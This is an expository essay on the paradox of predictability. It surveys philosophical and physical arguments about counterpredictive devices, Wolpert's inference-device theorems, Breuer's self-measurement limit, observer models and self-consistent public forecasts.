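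So the forecaster can know the answer and still be unable to give it, because giving it would change what the box does. Rummens and Cuypers show this by counting equations. For an external observer, the laws determine P and A, and the observer sets its own forecast, P*, equal to A, which gives three equations in three unknowns. An embedded observer's forecast is P itself, so the third equation becomes P = A. There are then three equations but only two unknowns, and a solution is not guaranteed.

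Forecasts made from inside a system often do hold. When astronomers calculate where Jupiter will be next year, their calculations have a gravitational effect on the planet, but it is far too small to matter. A device built to falsify any forecast it is told is the opposite extreme, because its action depends only on the forecast.

### Who can forecast the box?

Almost anyone can predict such a device correctly if they don't have to tell it their forecast. If the device shows a red light whenever the forecaster presses the green button, a bystander who sees the press can predict red and be right every time. The forecaster can also be right by keeping a second forecast hidden. If the device outputs 1 when told 0, the forecaster can tell it 0 and write the correct forecast, 1, on a slip of paper locked in a drawer.

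The box cannot falsify an external observer's forecast, because that forecast is by definition whatever the box actually does. Rummens and Cuypers point out that to do the opposite of the forecast, the box would have to do the opposite of what it does, which is impossible. But a forecaster outside the system can still fail. In some of Syrakos's examples, the forecaster must reach into a small set-up and move part of it to register the forecast, and fails just as an embedded one would.

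Another way out is to change what the buttons mean. If the forecaster and its audience agree that the green button means "red", the same box makes every forecast come true. Syrakos concludes that the box is counterpredictive only in combination with a rule for reading the buttons. With a suitable rule, even an ordinary pencil can be counterpredictive. If you must forecast whether an empty square on a sheet of paper will be filled a few seconds from now, and you have to say "empty" by filling it in and "filled" by leaving it alone, either forecast will be wrong.

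A simple box therefore falsifies only forecasts given in the code it was built for. Giving the forecast in a different code is less effective against people. The philosopher of physics Ismael notes in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) that a more sophisticated system could recognise a forecast in many forms and act against it in any of them.

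### The race to out-compute the other side

The modern debate began with a version in which nobody tells the device the forecast. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a person with the same information as the forecaster and the same ability to calculate. This person works out what the forecaster must be predicting and does something else, so keeping the forecast secret doesn't help. Scriven concluded that human behaviour contains an essential unpredictability, because the available information must lead either to a false forecast or to none.

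Rummens and Cuypers find the mistake in the word "imply". A body of information can logically imply something even if it is physically impossible for someone in the world to deduce it and act on it. In the example with the default 0, the information implies that the box will do 1, although the forecaster can't print that conclusion. The result isn't specific to people. By the early 1970s, the statistician I. J. Good and the team of P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans had pointed out that anyone could program a computer to falsify forecasts just as a person could.

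David Lewis and Jane Richardson had raised a different difficulty in 1966. Scriven's forecaster needs time to work out its opponent's calculation and what the opponent will do, and the opponent needs time to work through the forecaster's calculation. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time at once, but Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to grant this. Good's 1971 paper, *Free Will and Speed of Computation*, also made the outcome depend on speed.

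One can imagine the contest as a series of secret revisions. The forecaster sees that the box will answer 0 with 1, so it changes its forecast to 1. If the box learns of the change, it will do 0, so the forecaster changes back, and so on until time runs out. Rummens and Cuypers consider who wins:

- If both sides take a finite time over each revision, the outcome depends on the machinery. But for any forecaster, someone could build a faster opponent, so no forecaster can predict everything.
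- If both are infinitely fast, the forecast flips between 0 and 1 without ever settling. This is just the equation P = not-P again.
- If only the forecaster is infinitely fast, it wins, but in a disappointing way. It waits until the box no longer has time to react and then announces what the box is already about to do.

If t₁ is fixed in advance, the box doesn't have to compute faster than the forecaster. Even the fastest computer in the world has to press one button at 11:59, and the box then has a minute to pass a current through a crossed wire. The box doesn't have to simulate anyone, because the forecaster gives it the forecast. As Ismael says, the order that matters is the causal one. The forecast comes before the box's reply, however much time and computing power the forecaster has.

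Knowing more about the wiring would not give P = not-P a solution, although in 1968 Alvin Goldman attributed the failure to something the forecaster doesn't know. In 1970 Landsberg and Evans generalized the problem. If the action is some function f of the forecast P, a correct forecast must satisfy P = f(P). This equation has no solution for the box, where f is "not", but every P is a solution for a device that always does as the forecast says.

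Landsberg and Evans were replying to Donald MacKay, who had argued since 1960 that a person's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even in a mechanical universe. MacKay counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers object that, by this standard, no statement about what anyone will do is true or false, even one kept in a locked drawer that turns out to be right. The standard therefore assumes the indeterminacy that MacKay was arguing for. He was right that telling someone a forecast of their choice can make the forecast false, but that doesn't show that the choice itself is indeterminate.

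### Why chaos is not to blame

The box can act well within the prediction horizon, before chaos has enlarged measurement errors enough to spoil a forecast. For this reason, Dorst (2022) explains in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, it isn't enough to say that chaos prevents Laplace's intellect from existing inside the universe.

Some uncertainty always remains, however short the interval, but Dorst replies that an engineer can make the box robust to it. Suppose a lever controls the lights, and the green light comes on whenever the lever is within a certain range. Small errors about the lever's position then make no difference to the colour, so a forecaster with ordinary instruments has all the precision it needs and will still be wrong.

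The tent map shows how little chaos contributes to a device's ability to falsify forecasts. A forecaster that knows the starting value of x to within a millionth can predict it about 17 steps ahead. Suppose that at step 4 it announces whether x will be above or below 1/2 at step 5. The device reads the announcement and sets x at step 5 to 0.25 if the forecast was "above" and 0.75 if it was "below". Chaos would have enlarged the original error to only 32 millionths by then, yet the forecast is wrong. It would also be wrong if the forecaster had known x exactly or if the rule had not been chaotic.

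The same reasoning defeats a proposal the philosopher Richard Boyd made in 1972, that the laws might map one state to the next by a function no procedure can compute. Perhaps some universes are like that. But as Dorst says, the laws are computable in plenty of others, and someone could build the box there too. Even where the laws aren't computable, an approximation that is good for a few minutes would be enough to make the box's action predictable.

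### Is the forecaster missing information?

Ismael argues that the forecaster lacks knowledge of the total state of the world, which no embedded observer can have. The argument is clearest in special relativity, where no influence travels faster than light. The events that can affect something happening here and now make up its past light cone. The cone includes only nearby places a moment ago, and its radius grows by about 300,000 km for each second further back in time.

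At any time before 11:59, the cone of the light coming on at noon is wider than the cone of the forecast at 11:59 by one light-minute, or 18 million km, on all sides. Anything in that outer shell can affect the box by noon, but no signal from it can have reached the forecaster by 11:59. If a burst of radiation is 10 million km away at 11:59 and heading for the box, it will arrive 33 seconds later, and no signal could have warned the forecaster in time. Shortening the interval between forecast and action makes the shell thinner but cannot remove it.

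Newtonian physics has no such speed limit, so Ismael uses a different argument for it. However many facts the forecaster collects, the laws allow another universe with all the same facts plus one more object, whose pull changes what happens next. To deduce the future, the forecaster would also need to know that its list of facts is complete, and observing particular things can't establish that nothing else exists.

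This is a good argument against Laplace's intellect as an inhabitant of the world, but gaps in the forecaster's information can't explain why the forecast announced to the box fails every time. The forecaster who locks a second slip in the drawer has exactly the same gaps and gets the answer right. The unseen shell of space matters only if something in it is violent enough to break the box or interfere with the wiring, and that hardly ever happens.

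Dorst raises the related objection that the forecaster might guess the missing facts correctly. It would then have the complete state without strictly knowing that it did, and if it announced its forecast, the box would still make that forecast false. Dorst adds that even knowing the complete state seems possible in some simple universes. One such universe is a finite grid with labelled edges, whose cells switch on and off by a rule about their neighbours, as in John Conway's Game of Life. An inhabitant could explore the entire grid and work out its total state at some past moment.

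Ismael's solution has two parts. The first is that the forecaster is missing information, and the second is that the forecast interferes with the event it is about. Any calculation the forecaster could make of the light's colour depends on its own announcement. This second part is very close to Rummens and Cuypers's account, and it is sufficient for the case of the box.

### Are the laws still unfinished?

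Dorst thinks that if a correct guess must fail, there is a deeper puzzle about why a machine with two crossed wires should make it impossible to be right about the laws of nature. Suppose the forecaster has the right initial state, calculates correctly from what it takes to be the laws, and announces the result. If the box then makes the forecast false, the forecaster must have been wrong about the laws.

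Dorst answers with Humeanism, the view that laws are the best summary of everything that ever happens, past and future, and don't make any of it happen. Laws therefore depend on future events, as a melody depends on notes still to come. Announcing a forecast to the box is like guessing which tune a pianist is playing by striking a key on the same piano. If someone has rigged the keys, the guess changes the tune. On the rival view, laws govern events and already exist in full when the forecaster makes its guess, and Dorst finds it mysterious that the guess then can't be correct.

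The explanation has a serious drawback, as Dorst acknowledges. It works only if there is not yet any fact about what the complete summary will be, which requires the future to be unreal in some sense. This is hard to reconcile with relativity, which has no universal present to divide a real past from an unreal future.

This account also explains an error that the forecaster needn't make. In the example with the default 0, the forecaster is right about the laws, the state and the colour of the light, but doesn't announce the colour. Dorst's case rules this out by requiring the forecaster to announce whatever it correctly calculates. But then the error could lie in the calculation, and in a real machine we can see where the calculation fails.

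Syrakos gives an example of such a breakdown. Five dominoes stand in a row, and the first is about to fall. A computer with a mechanical arm must forecast whether the last domino will fall. It reports "fall" by putting a heavy block in a slot where it props up the last domino, and "stand" by putting the block in a slot where it doesn't. To make the forecast, the computer simulates the entire room, including itself, molecule by molecule. The simulation works until it reaches the moment when the arm moves the block. It can't continue without determining which slot the block will go in, and that depends on the simulation's own result.

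The programmer can tell the computer to assume an answer and correct it later. If it assumes that the domino will fall, the simulated arm props the domino up. If it assumes that the domino will stand, the domino falls. The program alternates between the two answers forever, or runs out of time and gives its current answer. The laws of the room were known and settled from the beginning, but no calculation can end in a true announcement.

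### Does the impossibility need an explanation at all?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think that a device that falsifies any forecast it is told gives us no reason to revise physics. They compare the paradox to someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, and adds that on hearing this you will choose not to have eggs. The claim contradicts itself without involving determinism or a perfect forecaster, and nobody feels a need to revise physics because of it. Garrett and Joaquin also replace Laplace's intellect, which calculates the future, with a being that receives news from it. The device defeats that being in the same way, so there is no need to argue, as Ismael does, that perfect forecasters can't exist.

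Dorst replies that a proof of impossibility can leave a good question unanswered. If someone asks what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object, logic shows only that the two can't both exist. It is more interesting to learn that neither can exist, because no force is the greatest possible and every object moves if pushed hard enough. Similarly, mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true to one that shows only that it is true.

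In *Time Travel and the Limits of Logic*, Loewenstein (2026) considers a traveller who goes back to kill his grandfather in infancy. Logic guarantees that he will fail, since he can't both exist and never have been born. Some impossible tasks need nothing to prevent them, just as nobody has to stop a painter from making a chair red all over and green all over at once. But Loewenstein argues that the traveller's failure does seem to need a cause, such as a slip or a jammed gun, and logic doesn't provide one.

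The box falsifies the forecast because its wires are crossed. When the forecaster presses the green button, current flows to the red light, and no coincidence is needed. This is why Rummens and Cuypers have the best argument. Garrett and Joaquin are right that no new metaphysics is necessary, but it is still useful to explain how the forecast comes to be false, which takes only ordinary physics. The only case that resembles the time traveller's is Dorst's, which stipulates a forecaster who knows everything, calculates everything and always tells the box the truth. Nobody has shown that such a forecaster could be built, and the domino example suggests how any attempt would fail.

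### Does the box show that people are free?

Much of the interest in the paradox comes from the hope that it makes room for free will in a deterministic world. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), a chapter of the book *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael asks whether you could adopt a policy of defying any forecast of your actions that you hear. Most people would say they could, and Ismael argues that this kind of freedom is compatible with determinism.

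Rummens and Cuypers suggest, more cautiously, that defying forecasts selectively might be one ingredient of free action. Unlike the box, people defy only some forecasts, depending on what else they learn. If someone tells you what you are about to do and you discover that they are using the forecast to manipulate you, you may well do something else. Deterministic psychological mechanisms could produce this selective defiance, which Rummens and Cuypers call take-it-or-leave-it control. But they deny that being unpredictable is the same as being free. The box is unpredictable in the relevant sense, and nobody thinks it is free. And if a friend correctly forecasts that you will help a neighbour repair a shed, you are no less free to help.

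Syrakos would like free will of the strongest kind to be real, but argues that the paradox doesn't support it. For Syrakos, a free person's choices would have to override the laws of physics. The dominoes falsify the forecast because they follow those laws strictly, and if the laws could bend, the forecast might have come true. If a person's brain responds to forecasts as the box does, that too is only a fact about its wiring. This seems right about freedom, at least for anyone who shares Syrakos's demanding idea of it. Whether the paradox helps explain why the future feels open is a separate question.

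Syrakos also holds that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Dzhafarov disagrees in a review of the paper (2023), arguing that there is a real gap between what is determined and what can be predicted, because the demon can't forecast whether it will move or stay, yet in an hour it will do one or the other. Syrakos is right that the task contradicts itself. But real forecasters face tasks of this form, for example when they must publish a forecast to people with a motive to upset it, and determinism can't guarantee them a true answer.

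### The resemblance to Turing's halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no computer program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a tester. Then we could write a contrary program that feeds its own code to the tester, runs for ever if the result is "it stops", and stops if the result is "it runs for ever". The tester is wrong in either case, so it can't exist.

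Turing's argument resembles the box, and the philosopher Victor Gijsbers has argued that Turing's result is the true source of the paradox. Syrakos objects that the halting problem concerns an unlimited future, whereas the box has to act at noon. Anyone can find out what a program will have done after a trillion steps by running it for that long, but nobody can always find out whether it will ever stop. Versions of Turing's argument with a time limit weaken this objection. They show that no tester can answer within a set number of steps for every program that runs slightly longer.

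Ismael has a better objection, aimed at the physicist Seth Lloyd, who uses the halting problem to explain why people can't foresee their own decisions. Even if a forecaster could solve the halting problem, the box would still falsify its forecasts. Turing's contrary program has to run the tester as part of itself, so it works only against testers that are programs, whereas the box works against anything that can press a button, including Garrett and Joaquin's being with news from the future. Scriven's original opponent, who has to reproduce the forecaster's reasoning to defy it, is much more like Turing's program than the box is.

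Takács agrees with Gijsbers and also concludes that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. Takács argues that once a forecast affects the system it is about, forecaster and system become one, so the forecaster must predict itself, which is impossible. But the forecaster with the default 0 easily predicts the one thing about itself that matters, which is that it will print 0. Takács also defines scientific determinism to include predictability from within. The box refutes that part of the definition, but not the claim that the laws and the present state settle everything that will happen.

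The box and the halting problem both involve a question whose correct answer depends on the answer given. Ismael's short example is to ask a supposedly all-knowing machine, "Is the answer that you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. This example needs no lights or wires, and no delay between the forecast and the event. The physicist David Wolpert has used questions of this kind to prove limits on prediction that hold whatever the laws of physics are and however powerful the computer is.

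## What do the general impossibility theorems rule out?

Wolpert proved that no machine or person inside a universe can be sure of answering every yes-or-no question about that universe correctly. The proof covers observing, remembering and controlling as well as forecasting. Thomas Breuer showed in 1995 that an observer cannot tell apart all the states of a system that contains it. In August 2026, three researchers worked out limits on what observers made of classical particles can learn about other particles.

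### Devices that answer questions

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history u covers all of time, so it includes the forecaster, the question and the answer. An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on this set. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, meaning the question someone asks it and any data and program they give it. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

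Let Γ(u) be the quantity of interest, such as whether the sky is cloudy or clear at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

To predict whether the sky will be cloudy or clear, the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?"

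Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories:

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, where the device answers yes exactly when Γ is 1. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device answers no and Γ is not 2. The device therefore has a reliable setup for "Is Γ 1?" and another for "Is Γ 2?", so it infers Γ. But setup 2 is reliable only because choosing it already rules out Γ = 2. The definition doesn't depend on how a device reaches its answer, so a device can qualify even if it is right by accident. This leniency makes the impossibility results stronger, because a device that cannot meet this definition cannot meet a stricter one either.

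Because the definition doesn't mention time, it covers prediction, observation and memory. The device is predicting if the setup comes first, then the answer, then the event. It is observing if the event falls between the setup and the answer, and remembering if the event comes before both. Control requires more. For each question about Γ and each of the two answers, a controlling device needs a setup that makes it give that answer and makes the answer true. Any device that controls a quantity also infers it, so a device cannot control a quantity it cannot infer.

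### Asking a device about its own answer

One quantity Γ that a device cannot infer is its own answer, Y. The questions about Y include "Will you answer no?", as in Ismael's example. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when it answers no, and no history fits that description. Wolpert calls this result the first Laplace's demon theorem.

A question that the device must answer wrongly can sound as if it were about the outside world. Suppose the device answers at 11 am. Let V be the set of all possible states of the universe at 11 in which the display shows "yes", and let V′ be the set of states they become by noon. The question is "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?" If the device answers yes, the universe is in V at 11 and therefore in V′ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the universe is outside V at 11. If the laws never merge two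 states into one, the universe is then also outside V′ at noon, so this answer is wrong too.

Wolpert points out that the device couldn't truthfully display the correct answer even if the programmer gave it that answer in advance. The forecaster facing the crossed wires failed for the same reason. Waiting until after noon doesn't help either, so no all-purpose observing or recording device can be infallible. Adding a second device for the questions the first can't answer, with an overseer to choose between them, doesn't solve the problem, because the three together form one larger device with an unanswerable question of its own.

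All this would be true even in a finite, classical universe with no chaos, and even if the device could send signals faster than light or solve problems that no ordinary computer can.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

A second theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other's answers. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

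If one device, Alice, infers the answer of the other, Bob, she has a setup for the question "Is Bob's answer yes?" in which her answer always equals his. If Bob infers Alice's answer, he has a setup for "Is Alice's answer no?" in which his answer is always the opposite of hers. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history their answers would have to be both equal and opposite. Whatever they answer, only one of them is right, Alice if their answers match and Bob if they differ.

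Two devices that are not distinguishable can infer each other. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices, and their answers always agree when it is off and always differ when it is on. Each device can then correctly answer "Is the other's answer yes?" with the switch off and "Is the other's answer no?" with it on. A contradiction would arise only if someone asked one device the first question and the other device the second at the same time, which the shared switch prevents.

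Three devices can infer each other in a ring while every pair remains distinguishable. Suppose each device has a switch that makes its answer differ from the next device's when on and agree with it when off. The number of disagreements around the ring must be even, or the last answer would contradict the first. So the arrangement works if the laws always leave an even number of switches on. Any two switches can still be set freely, but together they determine the third. Wolpert proved that no such ring is possible if all three switches are free.

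Wolpert also defines a stronger ability, called strong inference, in which one device can force another into any setup and then answer correctly about the result. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are linked. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert jokingly calls this and the previous theorem together a "monotheism theorem".

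### When occasional errors are acceptable

These theorems rule out guarantees of correct answers. To cover devices that are reliable but not infallible, Wolpert assigns probabilities to the histories and defines a device's accuracy. For each question about a quantity, he takes the setup that works best and subtracts the chance of a wrong answer from the chance of a right one. The accuracy is the average of these differences. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that answers by tossing a coin scores 0.

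With this change, two distinguishable devices can infer each other almost perfectly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a switch that selects the question they answer. At setting 1, the question is whether the other's answer is yes, and at setting 2, it is whether the other's answer is no. In 94% of histories, both switches are at 1 and the answers agree. The other three combinations of settings each have a probability of 2%, and in these the answers differ. Alice is right in 94 of 96 cases when her switch is at 1 and always right when it is at 2, so her overall accuracy is 0.98. Bob's is the same. Both accuracies can be as close to 1 as we like if the two switches are rarely enough at different settings.

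A strong limit returns if the switches are statistically independent, so that the position of one carries no information about the other. If each switch is also equally likely to be in either position, Wolpert shows that the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. To see why, let p₁₂ be the probability that the answers agree when Alice's switch is at 1 and Bob's is at 2, and so on for the other combinations. Then

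Alice's accuracy = ½ |p₁₁ + p₁₂ − p₂₁ − p₂₂|

Bob's accuracy = ½ |p₁₁ + p₂₁ − p₁₂ − p₂₂|

These add up to the larger of |p₁₁ − p₂₂| and |p₁₂ − p₂₁|, which is at most 1. Two numbers whose sum is at most 1 have a product of at most 1/4. So both devices can score 1/2, but if one is perfect, the other does no better than random guessing. Wolpert compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product of two quantities. The resemblance is only formal, since the theory of inference devices contains no measure of distance or time.

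### Is the result trivial?

In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he has always found it "pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it. He doubts that Laplace would have disagreed, but grants that spelling out the assumptions behind an idea is often useful. Wolpert concedes that the proofs of the demon theorems are "almost trivial" and says the theorems are interesting for what they imply about knowledge.

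The charge is fair for a single device. The proof shows only that the device can't answer a question about its own answer, and the version with V′ is the same question in another form. In a chaotic system, stretching and folding would soon turn V′ into fine threads running through the whole space of states. People don't need to know whether the universe is in V′ to make everyday plans. Wolpert accepts that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to infer a particular set of quantities rather than everything.

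The theorem about two devices is harder to dismiss, because people do want to know what other forecasters will conclude. Two trading firms, for example, may each try to predict whether the other's model will recommend buying. They can't both have a method that is guaranteed to work, even though neither firm is asking about itself. But if the clashing questions rarely come up together, both firms can still be right nearly all the time.

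The theorems still allow a device to infer the sky at noon, the positions of the planets and much of its own future behaviour. For any quantity, even one that another device cannot infer, there could also be some device that infers it. But this result is weaker than it sounds, because the lenient definition of inference also counts a device that brings about the answer it gives. Wolpert's proof uses a device that can always choose a setup in which the answer is no, like a weather machine that makes it rain when asked "Will it be sunny?" and then answers no.

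### A laboratory version

In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) propose building an experiment that makes a forecaster's prediction wrong. The forecaster can be any deterministic program, A, that reads a description of an experiment and predicts by a fixed deadline whether the experiment will record 0 or 1. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own code, so the experiment's controller can contain a complete description of the experiment. The controller runs A on that description and makes the experiment record the result that A did not predict.

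In the optical version, a half-silvered mirror gives a single photon two paths, and a second mirror recombines them. If the controller shifts the phase of the light on one path by φ, the photon reaches detector 0 with probability cos²(φ/2) and otherwise reaches detector 1. The controller uses only φ = 0, which always sends the photon to detector 0, and φ = π, which always sends it to detector 1. In an ideal apparatus the outcome therefore does not depend on quantum chance, and an ordinary switch with two lamps could replace the optics without changing the argument.

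Wani and colleagues are interested in quantum hardware because its control systems increasingly include programs that analyse an experiment and adjust it while it runs, as in quantum error correction. The forecast can fail only if A receives a description of the current run and its output can affect that run's result. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the description from influencing the current run through A. They can still store the description or use it to set up later runs, but the controller becomes less flexible.

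The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment. The design defeats only the program A that it contains. Another program with slightly more time could run A, reverse the result and predict correctly. In this respect, the design resembles Turing's contrary program more than the box with crossed wires.

### An observer's state is only part of the whole

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or partly random. The limit does not depend on a question that refers to its own answer.

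The result of a measurement has to end up in the observer's own physical state. If the observer is part of the system, two different states of the whole system that are identical in the observer's part must therefore give the observer the same result. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that at least one such pair always exists, in the classical case simply because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

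For classical systems, this is close to the counting argument about a forecaster's memory. If the world consists of three switches and one of them is the observer, each state of the observer is compatible with four states of the world. Breuer's version also covers quantum systems, where it implies that observers cannot measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system.

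Breuer's theorem is about distinguishing all the states, and an observer can do better if something has already ruled out most of them. For example, if the three switches always match, each one reveals the other two. But if the observer can't tell two of the remaining states apart, it has to make the same forecast for both. In a chaotic system those states may soon lead to different events, and the forecast will then be wrong for at least one of them.

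### What can observers made of particles learn?

Breuer's theorem does not settle how much an observer can learn about a separate object. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, answer this for a simple classical world of particles, each with a position q and a momentum p, whose rules of motion are linear. Each new position or momentum is a sum of fixed multiples of the old ones, perhaps plus a constant. Free particles and particles joined by ideal springs move this way.

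The rules must also preserve the Poisson brackets of classical mechanics. The bracket is 1 for a particle's position q and its own momentum p, and 0 for two positions or for one particle's position and another's momentum. Linear rules can stretch the distance between states but cannot fold the states back together as the tent map does, so the limits in this world don't come from chaos. These limits appear even if a particle has only three possible positions and three possible momenta.

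What an observer can learn depends on three things:

- **Its record.** This is the part of the observer's physical state that carries what it has learned. The record may be empty, or contain half of the state (for example, the positions of its particles but not their momenta), or be the complete state.
- **Its initial information.** A measurement needs some physical system to receive the result, such as a pointer. The observer may know nothing about the pointer's starting state, or half (for example, that its position is zero), or everything.
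- **The kind of learning.** The observer may want the object's state before the measurement or its state afterwards. Or it may want a repeatable measurement, which gives the same result if someone makes it again immediately, and so is informative about both.

With three options for each, there are 27 cases. In each case, the observer can learn either nothing, the object's exact state, or at most half of it. Learning half means learning only quantities whose Poisson brackets with each other are zero. For one particle, the observer could learn the position, the momentum or their sum, but only one of these. This is a classical counterpart of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The physicist Robert Spekkens had postulated the same restriction in a toy version of quantum theory, whereas Gonda and colleagues derive it from what the observer is made of and what it starts with.

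An observer with an empty record learns nothing in any of its nine cases. The other eighteen come out as follows:

| Initial information | Record | State before | State after | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| None | Complete | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Complete | Everything | Everything | Half |
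| Complete | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Complete | Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |

In all, the observer learns nothing in 13 cases, half in 5 and everything in 9. A half record can be enough to learn everything because the observer may be larger than the object. For instance, an observer made of two particles can use their positions to store both the position and the momentum of a single-particle object.

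### Why a complete record is not always enough

A small example accounts for the last four rows of the table. The object has position q and momentum p. The observer has two pointers, which start at position zero and have momenta r and s.

The observer first makes pointer 1 move by q, so that it shows the object's position. To preserve the Poisson brackets, this interaction must also subtract r from the object's momentum. The observer then makes pointer 2 move by the object's momentum, which is now p − r, and this adds s to the object's position. At the end,

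pointer 1 shows q and pointer 2 shows p − r,

and the object has position q + s and momentum p − r.

Suppose the observer knew only that the pointers started at zero, and its record contains only their positions. The observer then knows the object's old position and new momentum, which are half of the state before and half of the state after. If the record is complete, it also contains r and s, and the observer can calculate the object's exact state before and after.

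Even so, the measurement is not repeatable, because a second measurement of the object's position will give q + s instead of q. The observer knows the size of the disturbance but has not removed it. If the observer used pointer 2 to push the object back by s, the same interaction would subtract the object's momentum from the pointer's reading and destroy the reading. Gonda and colleagues prove that no other arrangement avoids the problem. With half the initial information, repeatable measurements reveal at most half of the object's state, even to an observer whose record is its complete state.

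The limit disappears if the observer knows from the start that r and s are zero. The pointers then disturb nothing, and the observer learns everything repeatably. So being part of the world does not by itself prevent an observer from learning everything about another part. In this model, at least, the limit also requires the observer to start with incomplete information.

### Why the future can be harder to learn than the past

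In the table, the columns for the state before and after differ only in the two rows with no initial information. An observer with a complete record but no initial information can learn everything about the object's past state but nothing about its future state.

The observer can learn the object's past state by swapping states with it. The observer then has a perfect record of that state, but the object takes on the unknown state of whatever the observer brought to the measurement, so the observer doesn't know the object's present state.

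An observer can know the object's new state only if the record is correlated with it, meaning that some combinations of the two cannot occur. But if the observer starts with no information about either the object or the pointer, every combination of their states is possible. Reversible dynamics map the full set of combinations onto itself, so every combination is still possible at the end, and the record reveals nothing about the object. Gonda and colleagues note that this reasoning holds for any reversible physics, not just their linear rules. In other words, prediction requires the same information to be in both the record and the object, while learning about the past requires it only in the record.

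Gonda and colleagues correctly conclude that prediction is more limited than learning about the past, but in their own results the difference disappears if the observer has any initial information about the pointer. Real observers usually have some, because they start with a blank page or a scale set to zero. But no process in the model can make a pointer's starting state better known than it was, and in the real world resetting a memory releases heat into the surroundings. Gonda and colleagues suggest that thermodynamics might explain why observers have this initial information, but they leave the question open.

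The model makes the observer's task easier in other ways. It assumes that the observer knows the laws and the details of the interaction, and the observer only has to predict the state immediately after the measurement. With linear rules and known laws, forecasting further ahead from that state takes only arithmetic, but in a chaotic world any remaining uncertainty about the state would start to grow.

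### Which assumptions matter?

None of these results needs chaos, and only the laboratory proposal limits the forecaster's computing power. They differ in most other respects.

| Result | Main condition | Does it need self-reference? | Does it need particular physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolpert, one device | Someone can ask the device about its own answer | Yes, in the question | No |
| Wolpert, two devices | Every combination of setups is possible | Only a loop between the two | No |
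| Wani and colleagues | The experiment can run the forecaster on its own description | Yes | A programmable controller |
| Breuer | The observer is part of the system | No | No |
| Gonda and colleagues | The observer's record or initial information is incomplete | No | Linear classical mechanics, for most cases |

Wolpert describes many of the proofs as elaborate versions of the liar paradox, but stresses that the devices don't need to be able to refer to themselves. The self-reference comes from the choice of question. A thermometer with a yes-or-no display, for example, could be an inference device.

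None of these limits requires chaos, but chaos makes some of them more serious. Breuer's theorem and the particle model describe gaps in what an observer can know about the present, and chaos turns those gaps into errors about the future. Many of the gaps would never matter in a stable system. Chaos adds nothing to Wolpert's result, because a device that must predict whether its own answer will be "no" is wrong as soon as it answers.

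## When can a published forecast still come true?

A published forecast can come true if the forecaster chooses one that will be right after people have reacted to it. Write F(p) for what happens if the forecaster announces p. The forecast is self-consistent if

F(p) = p

A published forecast p comes true if it is a fixed point of F, where F(p) is the outcome after p is published. For Jupiter's position, F(p) is practically the same for every p. Elections and prices are harder to forecast publicly because voters and traders read the forecasts and can react to them.

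In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people do, and he thought this must make it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the first formal reply to 1954, when two papers argued that a forecast can change events and still be right.

### Elections and markets

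Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a bandwagon effect adds half a percentage point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Announcing 55% then produces a result of 57.5%, but announcing 60% produces 60%. If voters favour the underdog instead, and the effect is equally strong, the forecast that comes true is 53.3%.

In 1954, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani studied forecasts of market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast. When the forecast p and the outcome F(p) are single numbers between 0 and 1, a graph is enough to prove it. The graph of F(p) against p lies inside a square, and the outcome equals the forecast along the square's diagonal. The graph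 starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because F is continuous, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

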